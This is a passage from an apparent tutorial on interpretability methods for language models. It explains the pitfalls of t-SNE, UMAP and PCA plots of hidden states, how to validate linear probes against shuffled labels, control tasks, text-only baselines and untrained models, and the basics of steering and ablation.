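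Finally, it moves the points around to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ p(i,j) log[p(i,j) / q(i,j)]

The sum heavily penalises separating neighbours. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to it. If the values are swapped, so that two distant points end up close together, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. Such a pair raises the sum only indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1 and this one leaves less for the others. Minimising the sum therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together, but only weakly constrains the distances between distant clusters.

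UMAP connects each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then computes a layout in which connected points attract each other and all points repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues also describe t-SNE in terms of attraction and repulsion, and explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which produces tighter clusters with more empty space between them. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP showed large, clearly separated topics and t-SNE showed smaller ones, such as individual countries, but neither plot gives the true number of clusters.

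### Which features of the map to trust

Near neighbours are the most trustworthy part of these maps. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a UMAP map of data analyses, treats closeness and cluster membership as reliable. Points far apart are unrelated, but doubling the distance doesn't make them twice as unrelated, and absolute position means nothing. This ranking is good, but "reliable" is too strong unless the neighbours have been checked. Bergam and colleagues cite a proof that any method for drawing data in a fixed small number of dimensions misrepresents neighbours for almost all datasets. A paper can check its map by reporting what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are also among its ten nearest on the map.

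Cluster sizes on a t-SNE map are unreliable because t-SNE chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point. The widths are smaller in tight clusters than in loose ones, so both kinds can end up the same size on the map. Empty space is also unreliable because repulsion can create it where the data are continuous. In the genetic data, a person with parents from two continents could appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two.

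Even a clear gap in a t-SNE map is a poor measure of how strongly the clusters are separated in the original data. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE gives the same maps if we add a constant C to every squared distance. This is because every term in the formula for p(j|i) gains the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. For example, suppose points in the same cluster are at distance 1 and points in different clusters are at distance 3. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes these to √1001 ≈ 31.64 and √1009 ≈ 31.76. The distance between clusters was three times the distance within them and is now only 0.4% larger, but the map is identical.

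Adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change a t-SNE map, and independent noise in thousands of dimensions does nearly that. This is part of the reason t-SNE is useful, since it can find faint groups that a method that preserves distances would miss. Clear islands on a map are good evidence that some grouping exists, but we need the original distances to tell how strong it is.

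The maps can also miss structure. Bergam and colleagues generated two high-dimensional clusters that t-SNE displayed correctly. When they added one point at the average of all the data, the two clusters merged into a blob in the map. In high dimensions, a point at the centre is closer to most points than those points are to each other, so it becomes a near neighbour of almost every point.

The evidence on outliers conflicts. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) classify both methods as suitable for finding outliers, largely because participants in an earlier user study found them better with these methods than with PCA. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often disappeared into ordinary clusters. An outlier on a map may be worth investigating,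 but a map without outliers is weak evidence that the data has none.

Researchers often ignore these limits. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and found that researchers often used both methods to compare distances and densities. They also found that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the twelve practitioners they interviewed used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise anything less familiar. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that researchers commonly read distances between clusters from unsuitable maps.

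To compare how far apart clusters are, Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, which reproduces all the distances as closely as possible. That works when two dimensions hold most of the variance. Neither method showed useful structure in the Wikipedia vectors, so it would be better to calculate the distances in all 768 dimensions and print them in a table.

### Plotting onto axes chosen beforehand

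PCA, t-SNE and UMAP are useful for finding patterns nobody was looking for. If the researcher already has a question, it is usually better to choose axes that answer it. For example, to test whether a truth direction also works for negated statements, one could put the truth direction on the horizontal axis and a negation direction on the vertical axis. If the truth direction works for both kinds of statement, the true ones will be on the same side of the plot whether or not they are negated. The truth plane, described in the section on truth and negation, comes from this kind of question.

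The horizontal position is the projection of the centred hidden state on the first direction. The vertical position is its projection on the second direction after removing that direction's component along the first, which puts the axes at right angles. Without this step, overlapping directions distort the picture. If their cosine similarity is 0.7, moving along one direction also produces 70% as much movement along the other, so two unrelated properties can look correlated.

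If a probe has overfitted its training examples, plotting those examples along its direction will show two clearly separate groups, even if the labels are random. The plot, like the probe's score, is therefore informative only for held-out examples. PCA doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the labels, so it is more surprising when two labelled groups separate along the first component.

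### Plotting changes across layers

A common way to show where a property appears in a model is to calculate the average hidden state of each of two classes at every layer, then plot the distance between the two averages. The raw distance is hard to interpret because hidden states often get longer with depth. If every vector becomes ten times longer, the averages move ten times further apart, but the classes are no easier to distinguish. Dividing the distance by the typical spread within the classes removes this effect.

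The distance is also above zero even when the labels are meaningless. If we split 200 texts at random into two groups of 100, the distance between their centres will be about √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.14 times the overall spread. Shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the distance each time gives a baseline for each layer.

The lengths of hidden states can also make a plot misleading. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, compared hidden states from 1,000 Wikipedia passages in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In roughly the last third of the layers, hidden states separated by a small angle tended to produce similar next-token predictions. Straight-line distance did not show this pattern when the tokens differed, because it also depended on differences in length. In a separate test with questions about months,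 replacing the direction of a late hidden state changed the predicted month, while changing only its length had almost no effect. For late layers, a plot of angles is therefore more relevant to the model's output than a plot of distances.

Fitting PCA separately at each layer causes a different problem, because the first component may represent different things at layer 10 and layer 20. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), the first component in Gemma-4-E4B tracked how positive or negative an emotion was at some layers but not at others, although the overall similarities between hidden states hardly changed. From a plot of the first component alone, the model would seem to have lost this information, but probably only the order or angle of the components had changed.

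### Stories as paths

The points on a map can also come from successive moments in one text, forming a path. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, draws such paths for short stories. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and synthetic stories, 2,500 for fitting and 500 for testing. They took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. Separately, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful and disgusting the story was so far. For each moment, they therefore had a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a set of six ratings.

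They made a UMAP map of each. They fitted the map to the 1,000 sentences that scored highest on each emotion, with at most three from any story, to define its outer regions. They then placed whole stories on it. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The story's path starts in a positive region, moves towards the negative emotions and returns at the end. The two maps look similar.

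To measure how similar the maps were, Bigelow and colleagues calculated the centre of each emotion on each map, then correlated the distances between centres. The correlation was 0.92 for emotions and 0.89 for six story genres. Distances on the map of ratings also correlated at 0.93 with human ratings of emotion words for valence (how positive or negative a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). Goodfire's *The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks* gives the example of anger and sadness, which are both negative but differ in arousal.

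These numbers are less impressive than they look, because six emotions have only 15 distances between them, and those distances come from UMAP maps, where the gaps between clusters aren't reliable. A third set of six concepts, chosen to be unrelated, still had a correlation of 0.71, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on the concepts having any natural structure. One possible reason is that the same sentences can score highly on several concepts, which would bring those concepts' centres closer together on both maps.

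Two results that don't depend on the map of hidden states strengthen the case. Linear probes at layer 9 used hidden states produced before anyone asked about emotions to predict the ratings of new stories, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the model towards one emotion also raised its ratings for nearby emotions on the ratings map. For example, steering towards sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Closeness on that map predicted the size of these side effects with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres.

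The smoothness of the paths is weaker evidence. The model's input after sentence ten includes everything it had after sentence nine, so successive hidden states would probably be similar whatever the model represented. Running the same stories with their sentences in random order would help show how much of the smoothness comes from the plot.

### Measures that need no picture

Several measures describe the shape of a set of hidden states in its full number of dimensions. The simplest is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, it is

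(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equal variances give 2. The variances of 18 and 2 from the earlier example give 400/328 = 1.22, so the data are close to one-dimensional. Haim and McNamee found that the hidden states of sentence-ending full stops spread over more directions and then fewer in the early layers, before the ratio stabilised. Passages in normal word order tended to have higher ratios than shuffled ones.

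The participation ratio counts straight directions, so points on a circle have a ratio of 2 even though one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point, so it is 1 for the circle. One way to estimate it is to count a point's neighbours within a small distance, then double the distance and count again. The count doubles on a line, quadruples on a surface and grows eightfold in a solid, so the growth factor is 2 to the power of the dimension. The estimate can depend on the distance chosen, because noise makes a thin curve look high-dimensional close up.

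Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of vectors for the same items, such as hidden states from two models. We calculate the similarity of every pair of items in each set, then correlate the two lists of similarities. Suppose the similarities for dog–cat, dog–car and cat–car are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other. The correlation is 0.99, even though the values differ. The models' hidden states can have different lengths, because RSA compares these similarities rather than the individual entries of the vectors.

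Canonical correlation analysis matches the two spaces by finding one direction in each, chosen so that the items' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Doubling the first entry of every vector in one space leaves the canonical correlations unchanged but alters the angles that RSA uses. This flexibility makes the method prone to overfitting. When the vectors have more entries than there are items, it can find a perfect correlation between unrelated data, so researchers first reduce the number of dimensions and then test the result on new items.

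### Comparing word associations with hidden states

With RSA, researchers can compare a model's behaviour with its hidden states. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether word-association experiments, which psychologists use to study how people organise meaning, reveal the similarities between a model's hidden states. They collected more than 17.5 million responses from eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns.

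In the forced-choice experiment, the model saw a word with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each word appeared with every other word exactly once. In the free-association experiment, the model produced five associated words for each noun, 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar responses. The researchers correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between the nouns' hidden states, using 500,000 pairs.

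The average correlation over all models and layers was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. It was 0.20 for FastText, a set of static word vectors, and 0.11 for BERT, an older language model. The average similarity in the other seven models was the best match, at 0.74, so most of the information in the choices may be common to all these models. Adding the experimental results to the other predictors raised the share of variance explained for new words only from 0.569 to 0.587.

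Schiekiera and colleagues calculate that forced choice recovers about 58% of the other models' match (0.43 / 0.74). The share is only about a third if the correlations are squared to give variance explained. Nearest neighbours also matched poorly. On average, only one of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was among its five nearest according to forced choice.

Free association probably did worse because of the experiment's design, not because it draws on different knowledge. Most pairs of nouns share few free responses, so the estimated similarities are noisy, whereas forced choice asks about every pair. The noun's context also mattered. Hidden states from a prompt such as "What is the meaning of the word…?" correlated at 0.43 with forced choice, compared with 0.35 for averages over 50 ordinary sentences. The match peaked about 30% of the way through the model for prompts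 focused on the word, and 72% of the way through for the averages. A plot showing the layer where "meaning" peaks would depend heavily on the choice of prompt.

### When the pattern comes from something else

Sometimes a few very large entries determine the whole plot. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. That one entry accounts for 10,000/14,095, or 71%, of the variance, so the first principal component will be almost identical to it. The plot would show almost nothing about the other 4,095 entries, even though the high share of explained variance would look reassuring.

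A vector entry that is large but nearly the same for every word doesn't affect PCA, which subtracts the average, but it can push cosine similarities close to 1. For example, the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999. If the average over all words is (100, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average for this reason. Haim and McNamee instead scaled every vector to the same length, because a few unusually long vectors can distort the variance. Scaling doesn't reduce the effect of an entry that is large in every vector, because it keeps the proportions within each one.

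A pattern can also come from the model's architecture, without any learning. In *Bag of Dims*, Amazon's Nalagatla plotted all 2,560 entries of Qwen 3.5-4B's hidden states as lines across its 32 layers, overlaying 20 different prompts. The lines form a lattice of diamonds that widens with depth and looks the same for every prompt. The lattice also appears in untrained models with random weights, so it is not evidence of something the model learned.

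Nalagatla attributes the lattice to drawing thousands of fluctuating lines on top of each other. It probably widens because the residual stream adds a new vector at every layer, which tends to make the total larger even when the additions are random. Training narrows the lattice in places, makes the bands asymmetric and stops the lines from spreading evenly around zero. Separating these effects from the rest of the pattern required a comparison with untrained models.

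Comparing trained and untrained models is also useful for maps with clusters. An untrained model gives the same word the same random vector each time, so texts that share many words may already form groups. If texts about football and cooking separate equally well in trained and untrained models, the separation is not evidence of anything the model learned. Haim and McNamee also measured untrained models and found that the participation ratio changed across layers differently than in trained models, which is good evidence that the pattern in the trained models came from training.

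### A checklist for reading a published plot

1. Find the method and its settings. For t-SNE or UMAP, see whether the clusters survive a different number of neighbours and a different random starting point.
2. On a PCA plot, look for the share of explained variance on each axis. If it is low, treat overlap as uninformative and look for plots of the third and fourth components.
3. On a t-SNE or UMAP map, ignore the axes, the sizes of the clusters and the distances between them. Look for the same comparison in the full space.
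4. Check where the colours come from. De Bodt and colleagues coloured their Wikipedia plots using clusters they had found on the UMAP map itself, and they warn against using those clusters for further analysis. Such colours are bound to match the islands.
5. If the researchers fitted an axis to the labels, check that the plot contains only new examples.
6. Consider what else differs between the groups. Prompts that cluster by type of reasoning, for example, might really be clustering by topic, length or wording. Colouring the same points by those features is a quick test.
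7. Find out whether the researchers centred or scaled the vectors, and whether the pattern remains after removing the few largest entries.
8. For a plot across layers, check that the axes stay the same and that the distances take the spread within each class into account.
9. Look for the same plot with shuffled labels, and for one from an untrained model.
10. Check the drawing itself. Stretching one axis changes the apparent distances, and in a crowded plot the points drawn last can hide an entire group beneath them.

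## Testing whether a probe has found what its label says

Suppose a researcher has 750 texts, half labelled "deceptive" and half "honest", and a model whose hidden states have 5,120 entries. A linear probe can classify all 750 texts correctly even if the labels were assigned at random, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that the probe has found deception. Good scores on new examples are better evidence, but they can still come from length, topic or particular words that correlate with the label.

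### Why a probe can fit any labels

To classify every example correctly, it is enough to find weights w and an offset b with

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every example i, where yᵢ is +1 or −1. This gives 750 equations with 5,121 unknowns. Such a system has a solution unless some equations conflict, for example because two identical hidden states have different labels. Points without any such coincidences are in general position. In d dimensions, a hyperplane (the flat boundary where the score is zero) can split up to d + 1 of them in every possible way. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate three points under any labelling, provided they don't all lie on one line. Four points can defeat it. If they form a square and diagonally opposite corners share a label, no line works.

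A perfect fit remains likely well beyond d + 1 examples. For n random points with random labels, the probability that some hyperplane separates them is

[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) derives this from a theorem by Wendel. For four points on a plane it gives (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 7/8. The probability falls to one half at n = 2(d + 1), which for 5,120 entries means 10,242 examples.

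Real hidden states behave similarly to random points. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six small training sets at 28 layers and found a perfect linear separation in 152 of the 168 cases. Reducing the number of dimensions makes a perfect fit harder. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes reducing hidden states with 2,048 entries to their first 16 principal components, using 784 examples. A probe on 16 numbers has almost no chance of fitting 784 random labels, but it also can't use any information outside those components. With or without this reduction, a probe can be judged only by its score on held-out examples.

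### Shuffled labels and random directions

A probe's held-out accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, and 50% is often the wrong one. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) found that their probe for grammatical properties of Latin words was right slightly over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done equally well.

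Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure gives a more general baseline, as it does for distances between classes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes 200 such repetitions per layer for a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. Each repetition includes the step that chooses the penalty on large weights. If the labels were unrelated to the representations, the chance of the real score beating all 200 shuffled scores would be about 1 in 201. When researchers report the best of many layers, they should also use the best layer for each shuffle.

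Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels rules out luck and excessive tuning, but not confounds, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else at once. If the deceptive texts are longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects only length will easily outperform the one trained on shuffled labels.

Another baseline is to score the same examples along random directions. The average AUROC over many random directions is always about 0.5, because reversing a direction turns 0.9 into 0.1, so the useful measure is how far individual directions fall from 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations, and the AUROCs stayed close to 0.5 in all six models.

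Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a very different spread of scores for random directions. Qwen2.5-7B had to split biographies containing a wrong year into separate claims, and it sometimes replaced the year with the right one from memory. A probe trained on other conflicts between text and memory separated the corrected claims from the copied ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer. But 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 there, so an AUROC of 0.85, which would normally look good, would have been within the random range. After correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and that result depended on how Yen drew the random directions.

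### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also do well by memorising words. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises "table" in a hidden state can label it a noun even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word a random tag, so that "table" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

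They used ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates most transformers, and 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy, but the large MLP could learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity rose to 31.4, probably because individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer.

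Many recent papers use "selectivity" for a less informative measure. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels for the inputs and takes high selectivity to mean that the representation really encodes the property. But if each example gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns in training helps with new examples. Any probe's held-out accuracy on the control then stays at chance, and selectivity is just the real score minus 0.5. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words, with the same random tags, appear again in the test data.

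A useful control task therefore needs random labels attached to something the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead it to the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes scored higher than this second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B.

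Low selectivity is harder to interpret, because a control task measures the probe and the representation together. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74% on random part-of-speech tags, even though other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper's explanation is that the hidden states already contain the identity of each word, so random tags can be partly read from them.

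### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy as the number of bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.152 bits when p is 0.9.

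In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to send the next batch in fewer bits, retraining after each batch. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the probe needs 100 examples before it can give each correct label a probability of 0.9. The first 100 labels take one bit each and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 examples instead, the total is 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the shorter code shows that the pattern was easier to learn.

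Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. On ELMo's initial word vectors, before any context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send (their description length), compared with 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by description length never did.

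A second method, variational coding, gave similar results. It includes the probe's weights in the description length and removes units that would make the total longer. The probe for ELMo's first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and kept 55 and 35 units for real tags but 272 and 260 for random ones. Description length therefore gives much of the same information as a control task, without requiring the right probe size in advance. But it doesn't expose a simple confound such as text length, which will produce a short code if it predicts the label.

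### Classifiers that see only the text

A direct way to test for superficial cues is to train a classifier on the text alone. The usual choice is a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, with more weight given to those that appear in few texts (TF-IDF).

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports how much of an emotion probe's accuracy simpler baselines can explain. With ten emotions, accuracy is 10.0% for guessing, 10.6% for shuffled labels, 54.6% for word counts, 54.5% for a probe on the initial token vectors, and 63.6% for the best probe, at layer 11. The best probe is 53 points more accurate than shuffled labels but only 9 points more accurate than word counts.

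How much the hidden states add depends on the property. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for word counts and 0.97 for hidden states, which is consistent with word counts handling phrases like "not bad" poorly. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), word counts outperformed probes at predicting the strength of the evidence behind medical claims, and adding hidden states to the word counts did not help in any of 22 models. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified most kinds of reasoning step better than text classifiers did, but the text classifier did slightly better on steps that break a problem into parts, because their wording is so stereotyped.

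A harder test uses examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that identify which abilities a query demands, and includes 220 such examples. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B got all three parts of the label right for 60% of them, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only methods.

If a probe predicts the label better than word counts do, that doesn't mean it has found something absent from the text, because the model computes its hidden states from that text. A better text classifier might do as well as the probe. Researchers also have to give the baseline everything that could have influenced the hidden states, including the prompt. When the suspected cue is easy to measure, such as length, they can instead regress it out, as the section on cognitive demand explains.

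### Untrained models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to human emotions, because they had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that probing has the same problem. In its example, a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a BERT model with entirely random weights.

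The words alone can give a probe a high score, just as they can produce clusters on a map, because even an untrained model gives each word its own vector. Probing an untrained copy therefore shows how much of a score comes from the words and the architecture. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on random layers placed above the same trained word vectors. The difference in selectivity was larger, at 31.4 versus 20.6.

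Probes sometimes work almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), they read chemical properties about equally well from a trained network that designs molecules and from an untrained one. The trained network was far better at designing molecules, so it had learned something that these probes couldn't detect.

If a probe does much better on the trained model than on a randomly initialised one, training made the label easier to read. But the trained model also represents topic, register and length better, so the probe may be using those instead of the property the label names.

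### Holding out topics, templates and datasets

Random cross-validation assumes that the test examples are new, but they are often near copies of training examples because researchers fill in one template many times or ask several questions about the same person. A probe with thousands of weights can then store what it learned about each person or template and reuse it in testing.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures this effect on questions about scientists. In Mistral, an MLP probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.87 with a random split and 0.68 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split. With a different detection method on the same questions, the score fell by only 0.02, so the size of the effect depends on the method as well as the data. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026),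 duplicates spread across the folds produced scores near 1.0 even in a control designed to contain no relevant information.

Leakage can also lower scores. Yen's training data for the memory probe came in pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one text in training and the other in testing, the probe gave the test text its training partner's label, which was wrong. At one layer, held-out accuracy was 24%, far below chance, and it rose to 56% when the split kept pairs together.

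Grouped splits don't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all versions of a problem in the same split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models. The comparison is still worth running because it takes almost no effort.

A stricter design holds out a whole category. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses eight types of scenario, training on seven and testing on the eighth, and repeats this until each type has been held out once. This rules out cues peculiar to one scenario type, but the probe could still rely on cues common to all eight. Testing on a dataset that other people built for another purpose rules out more of these. If the probe fails on new data, it may have learned the wrong thing, or the model may represent the property differently there.

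### British and Chinese academic personas

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) combined several of these checks. They asked Gemma-3-4b-it to write introductions to research articles as a British or Chinese academic. They paired each of 45 prompt templates with six personas, three per nationality, to produce 270 texts. They then averaged the hidden states of the generated tokens, excluding the prompt, and trained a logistic regression to predict the persona's nationality.

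| Check | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at layer 18, cross-validated on 216 texts | 0.968 |
| Same probe on 54 held-out texts | 1.000 |
| Shuffled labels, average of 100 runs | 0.499 |
| Text-only classifier, cross-validated | 0.371 |
| Text-only classifier, held-out texts | 0.463 |
| Trained on one family of templates, tested on another | 0.589 to 0.933 |

Because the vectors have 2,560 entries, a probe could easily fit all 270 texts perfectly, but the held-out scores and shuffled labels rule out simple overfitting. Two of the three families of templates were on academic writing and teaching, and the third was on critical theory. When the probe was trained on one family and tested on another, five of the six scores were above 0.844, so it can't depend entirely on topic. Jackson and colleagues also compared grammar and phrasing, such as the rate of hedging, across whole texts and found no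 significant differences between the nationalities. They conclude that the model has culturally different internal patterns that hardly show in its writing.

The text-only result is weaker support than it looks, because its score of 0.371 is well below the 0.5 or so expected from a classifier that finds nothing useful. The cause is probably the same one that lowered Yen's scores. The random folds split up the six texts from each template, three British and three Chinese. For any British text, the other five are two British and three Chinese, so a classifier that recognises the topic will lean towards the wrong answer. The score is therefore little evidence of whether the words differ by nationality. Keeping each template's texts in the same fold would give a fairer baseline.

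The same imbalance should have hurt the hidden-state probe, so its score of 0.968 is stronger evidence that the hidden states contain readable information. But the prompt specified the persona's nationality, and attention can carry this into every generated token, so the probe may have detected the instruction instead of a British or Chinese way of writing. The text-only classifier didn't have this advantage because it received only the generated text. The tests across template families don't rule out this explanation, because the same six personas appear in all of them.

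To check whether the probe was detecting the prompt's instruction rather than the property it is labelled with, one could feed the finished texts back into the model without the prompt and probe again. If accuracy fell to chance, the probe had been detecting the instruction. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the model uses the information when writing. Testing that would require an intervention such as steering or ablation.

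### Should a probe be simple or as accurate as possible?

Researchers disagree about whether to limit what a probe can learn. Hewitt and Liang favour simple probes, because a powerful one can combine features in ways the model never does. Their MLP probe often mislabelled singular proper nouns ending in s, such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect the MLP detected "proper noun" and "plural ending" separately and combined them itself. They still accept an MLP for harder tasks. In finding which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%.

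Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the opposite view. If the aim is to measure how much information hidden states contain about a label, every probe gives a lower limit:

information ≥ entropy of the labels − the probe's average cost per label

A balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe's average cross-entropy loss is 0.4 bits per label, the hidden states contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. A better probe, with a loss of 0.3 bits, raises that minimum to 0.7. On this view, the most accurate probe is always best, and a control task unfairly penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

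Pimentel and colleagues show that, under this definition, if every sentence produces different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, because the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. A perfect probe would therefore teach us only about the language, not the model. Their conclusion is close to Alain and Bengio's view that what matters is how easily the information can be extracted, though they don't propose a way to measure this. Voita and Titov's description length is one way, since it counts both the remaining errors and the effort of learning.

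The choice of probe can decide the conclusion. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, point out that one representation may do best with a linear classifier and another with a neural network, so using the same classifier for both favours one representation. Even repeated training runs of the same classifier differed by up to 8 percentage points on one task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that learned which tokens to attend to predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, while a linear probe got 32%. The attention probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that the probe reads out the answer rather than working it out. The random-label result can't show this, because a probe that solved the questions from information in the hidden states would also fail once the labels were random.

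The choice between a linear probe and an MLP depends on the researcher's goal. For a lie detector, the best probe is the one that works best on new data, however complicated it is. To test the claim that a model represents truth along a direction, the researcher needs a linear probe. A higher score from an MLP would show only that more information is available in some other form.

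## Testing whether the model uses a direction and whether it holds in new contexts

Held-out examples, control tasks and text-only classifiers can establish that a property is readable from a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether the output changes. They also need to repeat the test in other contexts, because a direction that works on short prompts can stop working later in a conversation, or even reverse.

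### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, and the later layers use only the first. If the second entry is high for negated statements and low for affirmative ones, a probe can read negation from it perfectly, but changing that entry will not affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general version. If we add a small vector v to a hidden state, the model's output scores change by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each entry. A vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 has no effect by itself. It also has no effect when we add it to another vector:

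J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

In the two-entry example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) therefore steer the model equally well, so we cannot determine which is the "real" direction by experimenting on the output.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so unused information can build up there, and a property can stay readable after the last layer that uses it.

### Steering and ablation

Steering replaces the hidden state h with

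h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Researchers use this formula both to test what a direction does and to control a model, for example to make it more polite or to change how slowly it reasons. Ablation replaces h with

h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

In the earlier example with h = (3, 0, 3) and v = (1, 2, 2), ablation leaves (2, −2, 1), whose projection on v is zero. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4, 7) and raises the projection from 3 to 9.

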